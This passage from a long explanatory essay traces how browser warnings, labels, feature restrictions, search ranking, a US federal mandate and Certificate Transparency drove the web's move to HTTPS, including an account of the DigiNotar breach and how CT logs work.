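| New text, old design | 32.1% |
| New text, new design, yellow background | 53.3% |
| New text, new design, grey background | 58.3% |

Chrome randomly assigned users to the four versions and ran them all in the same month, so the difference must have come from the design. The clearer text contributed almost nothing. Many more people obeyed the warning, but they didn't understand the danger any better. In a separate survey, the researchers asked what might happen if you ignored the warning while checking your email, and offered two answers. With the new text, 49.2% chose the right one, about as many as would have by guessing.

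Google released the grey version to everyone in August 2014. The share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later, so the effect wasn't just novelty.

Users now abandoned most visits that triggered a warning about a faulty certificate, but browsers still showed no warning for sites that had never used HTTPS.

### Labelling plain HTTP

Browser makers couldn't simply extend the full-page warning to plain HTTP, because nearly half of desktop page loads still used it in early 2017. Akhawe and Felt had found signs that people pay less attention to warnings as they see more of them, so showing one that often would likely have led people to click through.

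A small label in the address bar was a more realistic option. *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators* also tested wordings on 6,462 Americans, showing each person one combination of icon and text. "http" beside a black circle with an exclamation mark made 40% of people feel "not at all safe", compared with 58% for "Not secure" beside the same icon. Participants had been told to look at the label, so the test measured how people interpreted it but not how many would notice it.

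Chrome and Firefox then extended their labels over nearly three years:

| Date | Browser | Pages newly labelled |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Chrome | HTTP pages that ask for a password or card number: "Not secure" |
| January 2017 | Firefox | HTTP pages that ask for a password: crossed-out padlock |
| October 2017 | Chrome | HTTP pages once the user types anything, and all HTTP pages in private browsing |
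| July 2018 | Chrome | All HTTP pages |
| October 2019 | Firefox | All HTTP pages: crossed-out padlock |

This is an example of staged enforcement, applying a rule to one small group after another and measuring the breakage before each extension. Password and card pages were a sensible place to begin. They were a small share of all pages, an eavesdropper could do the most damage there, and a site with customer accounts was more likely to have someone who could fix it. Google also announced the steps months ahead, which gave owners of other sites time to act before the label reached them.

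The labels probably worked mainly by influencing these owners. DeBlasio and colleagues, who work on Chrome's security, concede that users can overlook such a label. But an owner sees the site every day, hears from the few customers who notice the label, and may have a manager who asks why the company's home page is labelled "not secure".

The label also doesn't have to frighten many visitors. Consider the hypothetical small-site owner again, for whom switching costs $20 more than it is worth, even with a free certificate. If the site earns $1,000 a year from its visitors, a label that drives away slightly more than 2% of them is enough to make switching worthwhile. If the certificate cost $178, the label would have to drive away about 20%. The labels were therefore much more likely to work after Let's Encrypt than they would have been before it. The owner's estimate of the loss also matters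 more than the actual loss, and few owners would have known how rarely visitors look at the address bar.

There is some evidence that sites responded to the warnings. Google reported in April 2017 that the share of desktop page visits going to HTTP pages with password or card forms had fallen by 23% since Chrome began labelling them in January. However, other sites were also switching to HTTPS during those months, so some of the drop might have happened without the labels.

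No published study appears to isolate the effect of the labels on adoption. Chrome introduced each label for all its users within a few weeks, which left no comparable group of sites without the label, and hosting companies were moving their customers to HTTPS in bulk during the same period. Between January and October 2017, Chrome labelled only login pages, so a researcher could have compared them with similar pages that had no password field. Google's 23% figure covers only the login pages.

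The labels had little to do with the first half of the rise in HTTPS use, because more than half of desktop browsing already used HTTPS in February 2017, a month after the first labels appeared. They also didn't move all browsing to HTTPS, since its use levelled off around 2020 even though Chrome was labelling every plain HTTP page.

### Features for encrypted pages only

Withholding browser features from a website puts pressure on its owner even if visitors don't notice or understand a security symbol. If the "find my nearest branch" button on a shop's website stops working, the owner will hear about it.

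In April 2016, Chrome stopped sharing users' locations with sites on plain HTTP, and Firefox did the same in August 2017. The restriction made sense for security because anyone on the network could read a location sent over HTTP.

Chrome required HTTPS for service workers from their introduction in 2015. A service worker is a script that a site installs in the browser to handle later requests, for example to show a page when the user is offline. If service workers worked over plain HTTP, an attacker on a café's Wi-Fi could install one in a visitor's browser, and it would keep controlling the site's pages after the visitor went home.

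Speed gave a wider range of sites a reason to adopt HTTPS. HTTP/2, a faster version of HTTP standardized in 2015, permits unencrypted connections, but the major browsers support it only over HTTPS. Five years earlier, large sites had worried that encryption would slow them down, but now a site often needed it to get the fastest connection. Ozment and Schechter had described this kind of bundling.

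Restricting features to HTTPS can't persuade every site owner to switch, though. A hairdresser with a three-page site doesn't need the customer's location or offline pages, and may never have heard of HTTP/2. There seem to be no measurements of how many sites switched to HTTPS to get a feature.

Browsers made switching to HTTPS harder by blocking insecure scripts on HTTPS pages. They block these scripts, a type of mixed content, because an attacker who altered one could take over the whole page. The rule is necessary, but sites could avoid it by staying on HTTP. Most browsers still loaded insecure images, which are less dangerous, and gave the page the same symbol as an HTTP page. Felt, Reeder and colleagues supported using that symbol because sites often had insecure images halfway through a move to HTTPS, and a worse symbol would have discouraged them from starting.

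### Making HTTPS compulsory for one site at a time

A site that redirects everyone to HTTPS is still vulnerable on a visitor's first request. If the visitor types example.org, the browser may send that request over plain HTTP, and the site answers with a redirect to the encrypted version. An attacker on the same network can intercept the request and keep the visitor on an unencrypted copy of the site.

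HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), standardised in 2012, lets site owners close most of this gap. The server sends the browser an instruction over HTTPS to use only encrypted connections to the site for a stated period, such as a year. During that period, the browser changes every HTTP address for the site to HTTPS before it sends anything. If the site's certificate is faulty, the browser blocks the connection and gives the user no link to continue.

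The instruction can't protect a browser's first visit to a site, because the browser hasn't received it yet. Browsers therefore come with a preload list of sites that must always use HTTPS. Google maintains the list, site owners submit their sites to it, and other browser makers draw on it. Google has also added entire top-level domains that it runs, such as .app and .dev, so sites on those domains must use HTTPS to open in these browsers.

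Preloading offers much stronger protection than a label, but a site's owner has to ask for it, and a mistake is hard to undo. If the owner forgets a part of the site that doesn't support HTTPS, visitors can't reach that part. Removing the site from the preload list takes effect only as people update their browsers, which can take months. Preloading therefore suits a bank better than a hobbyist, and it doesn't help with sites whose owners have never considered HTTPS.

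### Asking before every insecure connection

Chrome's developers eventually turned to a prompt for the sites that remained. DeBlasio and colleagues explain that a "Not secure" label appears only after the connection, when an attacker may already have read or altered the data. Some insecure connections never display a label because the HTTP address immediately redirects to an HTTPS page, and one such connection is enough for an attacker.

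In 2022 Chrome added an optional setting, "Always Use Secure Connections", which tries HTTPS for every site and asks the user's permission before falling back to plain HTTP. Making it the default would have meant a large number of prompts. When Thompson and colleagues announced the plan to do so in October 2025, they noted that a few per cent of page loads is still a great many, and that most users regularly came across plain HTTP.

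Chrome reduced the number of prompts by remembering the user's answer. Suppose someone opens 500 public pages a week, and the only ten that use plain HTTP belong to a bus timetable site they check daily. Chrome shows the prompt once rather than ten times. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*, reports that Chrome shows it again only if the user hasn't visited the site for at least two weeks.

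Google introduced the default in stages, as it had with the labels. It first turned on the setting for a small percentage of users in Chrome 141. The median user saw fewer than one prompt a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Google planned to extend it in April 2026 to more than a billion people who had chosen Chrome's Enhanced Protection mode, and to everyone in October 2026 with Chrome 154.

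Meanwhile, Google contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP page loads. Thompson and colleagues write that many of them had never given attention to switching to HTTPS, though it wasn't especially hard. Many used HTTP only for redirects, so no user would have seen the "Not secure" label and complained.

Google announced on 21 October 2026 that the prompt was on by default for all users, as scheduled, after it had reached the Enhanced Protection group earlier in the year. According to Pogorelec, early data showed that nearly 95% of desktop users saw no prompt in a given week and fewer than 1% saw three or more. Prompts were even rarer on phones. These figures are consistent with the trial, in which up to 5% of users could have seen three or more. They count only prompts, so they don't measure how many people turned back or how many sites adopted HTTPS in response.

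Users can still get past Chrome's prompt by choosing "Continue to site", and Oberoi (2026), in *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact*, explains how to turn the setting off. Google says Chrome is the first browser to show such a prompt by default for everyone and hopes others will follow.

Chrome can be much stricter with sites that already use HTTPS, because they can switch to another certificate. When Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting ECDSA P-256 CA keys, it gave the owners of affected sites just 102 days to get a new certificate.

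Private addresses, which can't get publicly trusted certificates, are the main exception to the new prompt. Chrome leaves them out by default, though users can choose to include them. Otherwise, people opening their home router's settings would be warned about a problem that neither they nor the manufacturer could easily fix. The risk is also smaller, since an attacker would have to be on the same local network.

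The exception used to keep some public sites on HTTP as well. A router's manufacturer might run a public setup page that sends commands to the router in the customer's home. If the page used HTTPS, the browser would block those commands as mixed content, so the manufacturer had to leave the page unencrypted. Chrome now lets an HTTPS page send them once the user allows it to reach devices on the local network. The setup page can therefore move to HTTPS, but the commands still travel to the router over HTTP.

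## Did search ranking and government mandates matter?

Browser makers pressured site owners mostly through the sites' visitors. Google could also pressure owners through its search rankings, and governments could order their own websites to switch to HTTPS. Google's ranking change applied to almost every public website but was a very weak incentive. The US government's order came with a deadline and a public list of sites that were behind, but it covered only federal sites.

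### A slight advantage in search results

Google announced on 7 August 2014 that it had begun to use HTTPS as a ranking signal, one of many factors that determine the order of search results. Google's *HTTPS as a ranking signal* (2014) described it as "a very lightweight signal" that affected fewer than 1% of queries and mattered less than the quality of a page's content. Google said it might strengthen the signal later, after giving site owners time to switch. In *Google Now Using HTTPS As A (Very Slight) Ranking Signal In Search*, Techdirt expected Google to do so and worried that the entertainment industry would now press it to use its rankings against piracy too.

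Companies that track search results soon looked for an effect. Perficient's *How Strong is HTTPS as a Ranking Factor?* (2014) reports that one of them, seoClarity, followed 50,000 searches and 218,000 websites for six weeks. Only 630 of the sites, or 0.3%, switched to HTTPS in that time. Their pages slipped slightly in the rankings, but by much less than results ordinarily move. Another, Searchmetrics, found no relationship between HTTPS and ranking, according to Search Engine Land's *HTTPS URLs Have No Discernible Ranking Benefit In Google Currently* (2014). Barry Schwartz, who wrote that article, had moved two of his own sites to HTTPS in August. Their traffic from Google fell by 0.63% and 3%, which he didn't consider significant.

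Neither study could have detected a very small advantage. If the signal affected 1% of queries, it would have changed the results of only about 500 of seoClarity's 50,000 searches, and few of those would have included a site that had just switched.

Gary Illyes, the Google engineer who proposed the ranking signal and wrote its code, gave figures on HTTPS use at a conference in October 2014. Search Engine Land reported that 10% of the web addresses Google had found used HTTPS, and that 30% of first result pages contained at least one HTTPS address. These figures don't suggest that HTTPS pages ranked better. The article inferred that HTTPS pages were unusually common in search results, but it was comparing a share of addresses with a share of result pages. If each of ten results had an independent 10% chance of using HTTPS, about 65% of result pages (1 − 0.9¹⁰) would contain at least one. HTTPS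 results may have clustered on certain pages, which would lower that percentage.

Google doesn't seem to have made the signal much stronger. In September 2015, Illyes said that it could break a tie between two otherwise equal results and that it was "perfectly fine" not to use HTTPS, according to Search Engine Land's *Google's Gary Illyes*. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: No Plans To Boost HTTPS Ranking Factor* (2017) reports that Google had recently considered giving the signal more weight but decided against it. In 2019, Search Engine Roundtable reported that Illyes still called it a tiebreaker, but wrote on Twitter that it measurably affected too many queries to ignore. Google's *The role of page experience in creating helpful content* (2023) similarly says that page experience, which includes HTTPS, can help a page when many others offer equally useful content.

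### The announcement and the ranking

Google's announcement may have influenced site owners more than the ranking change did. In 2014, the owner of the hypothetical small site discussed earlier would have had to buy a certificate, so switching to HTTPS would have been worthwhile only if staying on HTTP lost the site more than $198 a year. Suppose the site earned $1,000 a year, half of it from people who found it through Google. If it disappeared from 1% of their searches, it would lose only about $5. An owner who had heard only that Google now favoured secure sites might have feared a much bigger loss, but that loss would have had to reach about 40% of the site's income from Google to justify buying a certificate.

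Some site owners did react. Orbit Media's *SEO and HTTPS* describes clients phoning the web agency almost at once to ask whether they needed a certificate. The response of CNET, a technology news site, is better documented. Justia (2017) summarises a talk by John Sherwood, an engineering executive at CNET's parent company, who said CNET began discussing a full move to HTTPS in late 2014 because of the ranking announcement. By early 2015 it had paused the project because there were too many problems with the companies that delivered its pages, advertisements and video. It resolved these problems in late 2015 and finished the move in October 2016.

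The announcement got CNET, a large publisher, to consider HTTPS, but CNET couldn't switch until its suppliers supported it. CNET is also only one company, and it gave this account at Google's own developer conference. The travel site Trivago, whose move a Google speaker described at the same session, switched instead because it wanted browser features that worked only over HTTPS.

seoClarity's 0.3% suggests that few owners rushed to switch, although six weeks is a short time for a project that took CNET two years. Search Engine Roundtable's *Some SEOs Switching Back To HTTP After Seeing No Rank Changes* describes owners who had switched, saw no improvement and thought about going back. Relying on search traffic could even be a reason to stay with HTTP, since moving a site changes every address on it, and a mistake could cost it the rank it already had. CNET had worried about this, but its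 search performance improved after the move.

Moz, a company that sells search marketing tools, has a longer record of results on Google's first page. Search Engine Watch's *HTTPS websites account for 30% of all Google search results* (2016) reports that, by Moz's count, HTTPS accounted for 7% of these results before the announcement, 8% a week later and 32.5% in late June 2016. The share reached half about nine months after that. Moz saw no big jumps, so it attributed the growth to steady adoption rather than changes in Google's ranking, according to Search Engine Journal's *Half of Google's First Page Results are HTTPS, According to Moz*.

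We can't tell from these figures how many owners responded to the announcement. The share would also rise if Google ranked existing HTTPS pages higher, or if a few sites that appear in many searches switched. In December 2015, Google announced in *Indexing HTTPS pages by default* that it would start looking for the HTTPS versions of pages, so a result could then change from HTTP to HTTPS without the owner doing anything.

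A better test would compare sites that depended heavily on Google with similar sites that didn't, before and after August 2014. If rankings mattered, online shops that got most of their orders through search, for example, should have switched sooner than shops that got them through email newsletters. Felt and colleagues' country figures allow a very crude version of this test. In February 2017, HTTPS carried 55% of page loads in Chrome on Windows in Russia, where Google had a strong local rival in Yandex, and only 36% in Japan, where Google was dominant. We'd expect the opposite if fear of Google's rankings had driven adoption. But page loads mostly reflect a country's largest sites, and Japan and Russia differ in many other ways.

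### An order to every federal website

The US government took a more direct approach and ordered federal agencies to serve all their public websites only over HTTPS. Tony Scott, the government's chief information officer, gave the order in *Policy to Require Secure Connections across Federal Websites and Web Services*, a memorandum dated 8 June 2015 and known as M-15-13. Scott worked in the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run.

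*The HTTPS-Only Standard*, a web version of the order from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), required new sites to comply from launch and existing ones by 31 December 2016. Sites also had to use HSTS, which makes browsers refuse unencrypted connections. OMB treated all browsing as sensitive, so agencies couldn't skip encryption by arguing that their pages were harmless. A public website called Pulse tracked which agencies had complied.

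18F, a digital services team within the U.S. government, scanned about 1,000 executive-branch domains roughly once a week for 18 months. Its *Tracking the U.S. government's progress on moving to HTTPS* (2017) reports that the share supporting HTTPS rose from around 30% to around 75%, and the share with HSTS from 2% to 43%. Support was lower among some 26,000 subdomains, many of which were abandoned or used only for testing. No agency had a complete list of its subdomains. FedScoop's *Three-quarters of executive-branch parent .gov domains now support HTTPS, 18F says* (2017) reports that 77% of visits went to sites with HTTPS, but only 66% went to sites that enforced it.

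Many agencies missed the deadline. Government Technology's *More than 300 Federal .gov Websites Fail to Meet Domain Encryption Deadline* counted about 345 unencrypted sites on Pulse at the end of 2016, including those of the Census Bureau and the Department of Veterans Affairs.

18F argued that agencies wouldn't have switched without a mandate, because in October 2016 only about 33% of the Alexa Million supported HTTPS, roughly where the government had started. Comparing rates of change is a fairer test. Support on .gov domains rose by 45 percentage points in 18 months. In the Alexa Million, it rose by 10 points in ten months, and at that rate would have risen by 18 points in 18 months. On a list of 100 leading sites that Google tracked, it rose by 15 points in a year, or about 22 points over 18 months, which is still about 23 points less than the gain on government sites.

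This is only a rough estimate, since federal agencies differ from other organisations and the periods overlap only partly. 18F also had an interest in the policy's success, though it published its data and code. The timing adds some support, since adoption rose sharply in December 2016, just before the deadline. Chrome was about to start labelling login pages as insecure, which may have led some agencies to act sooner. But the December rise was especially sharp for HSTS, which M-15-13 required but sites didn't need to avoid Chrome's label.

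In October 2017 the Department of Homeland Security issued a broader order covering web and email security. A 2014 law lets the department issue compulsory directives to civilian agencies, according to GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020), an audit for Congress. Nextgov's *Just Over Half of Agencies Met a Web Encryption Security Deadline* (2018) quotes a department official as saying that HTTPS compliance rose from about 35% to 70% by the deadline four months later. The starting figure is well below 18F's 75% because the two orders differed in scope, so the two figures aren't comparable. NASA was 97% compliant with the full set of web requirements, while Homeland Security's own sites were 20% compliant. MeriTalk put overall compliance with both orders at 74% in October 2018, up from 54% in February.

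In an audit released in April 2019, the Internet Society found that encryption among the top 100 federal sites had risen from 91% in 2017 to 100% in 2018. No other group in the audit reached 100%. Over the same period, banks went from 76% to 91%, and internet providers and hosting companies from 70% to 91%. No US mandate like the federal one covered the hosting companies, but they gained more than the government sites because they had further to go.

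### Public comparison

Pulse did more than record compliance. 18F reported that agencies asked many technical questions about improving their results, and Homeland Security sent reports directly to agencies' security officers. Anyone could test a public website from outside, which gave the scoreboard an advantage over many other compliance checks. GAO found that Homeland Security did not consistently verify agencies' self-reported progress under its directives.

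Interior Department sites that were missing from Pulse, the public scoreboard, complied less often than those on it. Pulse showed the department as 93% compliant in early 2018. But the Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Department of the Interior Generally Complied With Email and Web Security Mandates* found another 357 public sites that Pulse could not test, and only 48% of those complied. Officials may have neglected these sites because Pulse didn't list them. However, people could reach them only through numerical addresses or unusual ports, so they were probably also harder to secure and easier to forget.

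Google tried to get private companies to adopt HTTPS by comparing their sites publicly. In March 2016 it began publishing the HTTPS status of 100 popular sites that it did not own. In *Securing the web, together*, Chin Feman and Willis (2016) said they hoped this would encourage others to encrypt. SecurityWeek promptly named Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and eBay among the companies whose sites lacked HTTPS or used outdated encryption. Google offered to help the listed sites switch by the end of the year. Others made similar comparisons, including Secure the News, which tracked news sites (EFF, 2017).

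The share of sites on Google's list that used HTTPS by default rose from 24% in February 2016 to 44% a year later, and a Google speaker gave the figure as 56% in May 2017. Much of the first year's progress came from sites that already offered HTTPS on request and then made it the default. These companies had less work left, so publicity may have been enough to persuade some of them.

There is no good way to check whether Google's list sped up adoption, because the published figures begin only weeks before it appeared. Comparing the listed sites with the next 100 most popular sites might have shown whether being named made a difference, but nobody seems to have done so.

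### Dividing the credit

By early 2017 site owners had been through several years of overlapping campaigns. The table sets the main ones beside Felt and colleagues' scans.

| Date | What changed | Default HTTPS, Google's top 100 | HTTPS available, Alexa Million |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | Google's ranking signal | – | – |
| June 2015 | US federal mandate | – | – |
| December 2015 | Let's Encrypt opens to the public | – | – |
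| February 2016 | – | 24% | – |
| March 2016 | Google publishes its list | – | – |
| April 2016 | Chrome limits location sharing to HTTPS; WordPress.com extends HTTPS to all customers' own domains | – | 30% |
| September 2016 | Google announces labels for login pages | – | – |
| October 2016 | – | – | 34% |
| January 2017 | Chrome and Firefox start labelling login pages | – | – |
| February 2017 | – | 44% | 40% |

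The timing of HTTPS growth doesn't establish that Google's labels caused it. HTTPS availability in the Alexa Million grew by about 0.6 percentage points a month between April and October 2016, then by about 1.7 points a month until February. The faster growth followed Google's announcement of the labels. But an owner who wanted to avoid a label had to send visitors to the encrypted version, and default HTTPS grew hardly any faster than before, rising from 5% to 8% in the first period and to 10% in the second. Where sites had certificates but no redirects, hosting companies seem more likely to have been responsible than owners worried about a label. This is uncertain, because the list of a million sites changes constantly, and the scans tested home pages and so would have missed sites that encrypted only their login pages.

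Felt and colleagues attributed growth among top sites to public demand for HTTPS and to features that required it, such as service workers. They credited Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms such as Squarespace for growth among less popular sites. They expected widespread adoption among those sites to take another five years unless a tool, hosting service or outreach effort produced a breakthrough.

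"Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web" did not test these explanations, and its authors had an interest in HTTPS succeeding. Four of the six worked at Google, which ran the ranking signal, the public list and Chrome's labels. One worked at Mozilla, which helped to start Let's Encrypt. The sixth, Richard Barnes of Cisco, later co-wrote the 2019 paper about Let's Encrypt. The paper concluded that efforts to promote HTTPS were succeeding, but it said only that the ranking signal encouraged adoption "in theory" and gave it no specific credit for the growth it measured. That caution carries some weight because most of the authors worked at Google and had reason to credit the signal.

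A convincing estimate of a campaign's effect would need a control group of similar sites that the campaign had not reached. Google could have created one by introducing the ranking signal in some countries a year before others. Because it applied the signal everywhere, researchers can only compare sites before and after its introduction, and other things were changing at the same time.

Even perfect data might not yield a single share for each cause. In the earlier example, a free certificate and a $25 penalty together persuaded the small site's owner to switch. If either had been missing, the site would have stayed on HTTP, so either could be given all the credit. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, averages what each cause adds over every order in which the causes could be introduced. Here it would give half the credit to each, but it is a rule for dividing credit fairly and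 doesn't explain why the owner switched.

These problems don't much weaken the evidence that hosting companies and lower costs helped spread HTTPS among less popular sites, because some hosting companies encrypted their customers' sites in bulk. We know less about why they did it. In August 2014, Cloudflare promised in *Google Now Factoring HTTPS Support Into Ranking* that all its customers would get free HTTPS by mid-October, and it advertised its paid plans as a quick way to rank higher in the meantime. The ranking signal may therefore have helped hosting companies sell HTTPS, even if it gave individual sites almost no advantage.

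The federal mandate has the best evidence of effect of any single campaign, because the sites it covered can be compared with sites it did not. But it covered few sites. A 45-point rise across 1,000 domains is about 450 domains, while a 10-point rise across the Alexa Million is nearly 100,000 sites. OMB had predicted that federal investment would speed up adoption across the internet. Agencies may have pushed some of their suppliers to support HTTPS, but no one seems to have measured how far the effect spread beyond government.

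## How was Certificate Transparency made compulsory?

Free certificates, browser labels and mandates brought HTTPS to more sites, but any trusted CA could still sign a certificate for a site whose owner had never requested one. Google responded with Certificate Transparency (CT), under which CAs record their certificates in public logs and browsers reject certificates that lack evidence of logging. Chrome made CT a general requirement about five years after the design was published, and most website owners never had to do anything.

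### The DigiNotar attack

In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA that browsers trusted worldwide. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) describes the security company Fox-IT's investigation. The intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June, reached the network that held the certificate-signing servers on 1 July, and produced the first false certificate on 10 July.

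DigiNotar discovered the intrusion on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about. By the end of the month it thought it had contained the problem, but it had missed a wildcard certificate for google.com. For weeks somebody used that certificate to impersonate Google to people in Iran, most likely by planting false addresses in DNS servers. Most browsers showed no warning because they trusted the CA that issued the certificate. The attack came to light on 28 August, when someone posted the certificate publicly.

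Many browsers had checked with DigiNotar's server whether the certificate was still valid. Those checks came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The address count is only a rough guide to the number of victims, since several people can share an address and some older browsers never made these checks.

The investigators identified 531 false certificates but couldn't tell whether there were more. The intruder had controlled all eight servers that signed certificates, and DigiNotar kept its signing records on those same servers. Someone had deleted or altered some of the records, so a certificate could have been issued even if the records didn't show it. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their root stores, and the company went bankrupt that September.

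An outside record of certificates would have helped, and a few projects were already compiling one by scanning the internet. Google ran one for a while, according to the article *Certificate Transparency*. But a scanner in California connecting to Google in August 2011 would have received the real certificate. To find the false one, it would have had to be inside a network where the attacker was redirecting traffic.

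The technical standard *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), written by three Google employees, put the burden of logging certificates on CAs instead. Under this design, a browser would refuse any certificate that a CA had not submitted to a public log, so an attacker could no longer use a false certificate in secret.

### How the logs work

A log is a public list of certificates that its operator can add to but can't secretly rewrite. This property depends on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint called a hash. The logs use SHA-256, which produces 32-byte hashes. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to find two files with the same hash.

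The operator arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. Suppose a log contains eight certificates. The operator hashes each one to get H1 to H8, then joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left:

```
                    root
              /              \
         H1-4                  H5-8
        /    \                /    \
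    H1-2      H3-4        H5-6      H7-8
    /  \      /  \        /  \      /  \
  H1    H2  H3    H4    H5    H6  H7    H8
```

Writing ‖ for "joined to", the two rules are

leaf = SHA-256(0 ‖ certificate entry) and parent = SHA-256(1 ‖ left ‖ right).

The 0 and 1 at the front stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a certificate. Changing any certificate in the log changes the root. At regular intervals, the operator signs a statement, called the tree head, that contains the root, the time and the number of entries.

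Someone who has certificate 3 and the tree head can check that the log contains the certificate without downloading the other seven. The log supplies H4, H1-2 and H5-8. The checker computes H3 from the certificate, then combines it with H4 to get H3-4, that with H1-2 to get H1-4, and that with H5-8 to get the root. If the result matches the root in the tree head, the certificate is in the log.

This is an inclusion proof, and here it takes three hashes. Each doubling of the log adds one hash, so a proof for a log of *n* certificates needs about log₂ *n* hashes. For a billion certificates, that is 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

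A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose the log had six entries yesterday and has eight today. Yesterday's root was the hash of H1-4 and H5-6. The log supplies those two hashes and H7-8. The checker combines the first two to reproduce yesterday's root, then uses all three to compute today's. If the operator had removed or altered one of the six old certificates, no set of hashes would produce both roots.

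An operator could still keep two separate trees, each of which would pass these tests, and show one to investigators and the other to victims. Laurie and colleagues expected people who check logs to catch this by comparing the tree heads they had received. Because the operator signs every tree head, two conflicting ones are undeniable proof of cheating.

Logging a certificate doesn't establish that it is legitimate, because logs accept any certificate with a chain of signatures leading to a known CA. This requirement keeps out spam and records who was responsible for the certificate. It is up to monitors to read the logs and find certificates that shouldn't be there. In 2011, a monitor working for Google would have needed only to look for a google.com certificate from a CA that Google didn't use.

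### Why browsers accept a promise

A browser could demand an inclusion proof before opening each page, but fetching one from the log would slow the connection and tell the log's operator which site the user was visiting. CAs would also have to wait for the operator to update the tree before they could deliver a certificate. The designers therefore had logs issue a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed period. The usual procedure is:

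1. The CA prepares a precertificate, which has the contents of the planned certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it.
2. It sends the precertificate to several logs.
3. Each log immediately returns an SCT.
4. The CA puts the SCTs into the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the site.
5. The logs add the entry to their trees before the promised deadline.
6. When a visitor connects, the browser checks the signatures on the SCTs against its own list of approved logs.

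The precertificate solves a circular problem, because the SCTs have to go inside the certificate but the logs must receive the certificate before they can issue SCTs. A server can also send SCTs separately while the connection is being set up, which some large companies prefer. Either way, the browser doesn't need to contact a log. In September 2018, checking the SCTs took Chrome a median of 1.1 milliseconds.

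A log could issue an SCT and never publish the certificate. Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency SCT Auditing* points out that a CA and two log operators could collude to produce a secret certificate that browsers would accept. For this reason, Chrome originally required between two and five SCTs, including at least one from a Google log and one from a log run by somebody else.

Under that rule, DigiNotar's intruder would have had to either send the false Google certificate to public logs, where Google could find it, or take over at least two logs as well as the CA. Having several SCTs also protects ordinary sites, because if Chrome stops trusting one log, a certificate with enough SCTs from others can keep working.

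Chrome's requirement that certificates be logged in a Google log made every CA dependent on Google. Hardenize's *Chrome Removes One Google Log Requirement from CT Policy* reports that Chrome dropped this requirement for certificates issued from 15 April 2022, so that Google's logs would no longer be a single point of failure. Google's *Certificate Transparency*, the current policy, requires SCTs from at least two different operators, none of which has to be Google.

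### One group of certificates at a time

The 2013 standard said that browsers must reject certificates without SCTs. If Chrome had followed it immediately, nearly every HTTPS site would have stopped working in Chrome. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications* (Scheitle et al., 2018) reports that the logs held few certificates at that point, mostly from Google and GoDaddy. CAs had commercial and privacy reasons not to log their certificates. For example, a public log shows competitors who a CA's customers are, and it can reveal the names of a company's internal servers.

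Chrome therefore introduced the requirement in stages:

| Start | Certificates covered | Penalty for missing SCTs |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | Extended-validation certificates | Chrome hid the company's name |
| June 2016 | New certificates from Symantec | Full-page warning |
| September 2017 | Sites that opted in | Full-page warning |
| May 2018 | All newly issued, publicly trusted certificates | Full-page warning, from late July |

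The first penalty was mild, since a site without SCTs still loaded and only lost the company name beside its address. But that name was the most visible benefit of buying these expensive certificates.

Chrome also exempted extended-validation certificates that were already in the logs. At first, the exemption preserved the name on more than 70% of connections using extended-validation certificates. A year later, it did so on about 7%. Google removed the exemption in June 2017. The share of these connections that lost the name never exceeded 4%.

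Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, in *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web* (2019), used the logs to see when CAs responded. Google had announced the rule in September 2013, with a deadline of January 2015, but most CAs didn't start adding SCTs until the month before the deadline. This is good evidence that they acted because of the deadline. If they had gradually become convinced that logging was valuable, they would have started at different times over those sixteen months. A few still ignored the rule after the deadline. Verizon's CA issued 8,556 extended-validation certificates from January 2015 to July 2018, and 8,550 of them contained no SCTs.

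The next stage was a response to misconduct by Symantec, which had issued test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) announced that all new Symantec certificates would have to comply with CT from June 2016. When Chrome began enforcing this, several popular sites broke. Some large public sites had accidentally selected a Symantec option that hid their full domain names from the logs, and Chrome rejected the resulting SCTs. In the week ending 9 September 2016, CT problems caused 1.2% of Chrome's certificate errors, but this share fell to 0.3% within five weeks as sites fixed the mistake.

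The opt-in that followed in 2017 worked much like HSTS. A site, such as a bank's, could tell Chrome to require SCTs on later visits, which gave it some protection against unlogged certificates before the general rule took effect.

Google had announced that general rule on 24 October 2016, planning to apply it a year later. In April 2017, after hearing from CAs, businesses and other browser makers, Sleevi (2017) postponed it by six months in *Certificate Transparency in Chrome*. Fifty-five people from these groups had attended a two-day conference in February. The delay gave other browser makers time to develop their own support and businesses time to get controls for their internal certificates. Scheitle and colleagues found that CAs' use of the logs remained fairly weak after the 2016 announcement.

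In February 2018, O'Brien sent every known CA a notice asking them to finish testing by the end of March (*Certificate Transparency Enforcement in Google Chrome*, 2018). Doug Beattie of GlobalSign, a CA, replied that someone had recently reported some of its SCTs as invalid. GlobalSign had found that the precertificate and the final certificate sometimes listed items in a different order, and it expected to fix this before the deadline.

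O'Brien (2018) explains in *Certificate Transparency Enforcement in Chrome and CT Day in London* that the rule covered certificates issued after 30 April 2018, and that users could see the new warning from about 24 July, when Chrome 68 came out. Certificates from a company's own private CA were exempt.

Using the issue date meant that no working certificate suddenly became invalid. A site owner who had bought a two-year certificate in March 2018 could use it until it expired, and the replacement would normally come with SCTs in it. The rule reached more sites every month without another deadline. But a dishonest CA could backdate a false certificate to avoid the logs.

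### What broke

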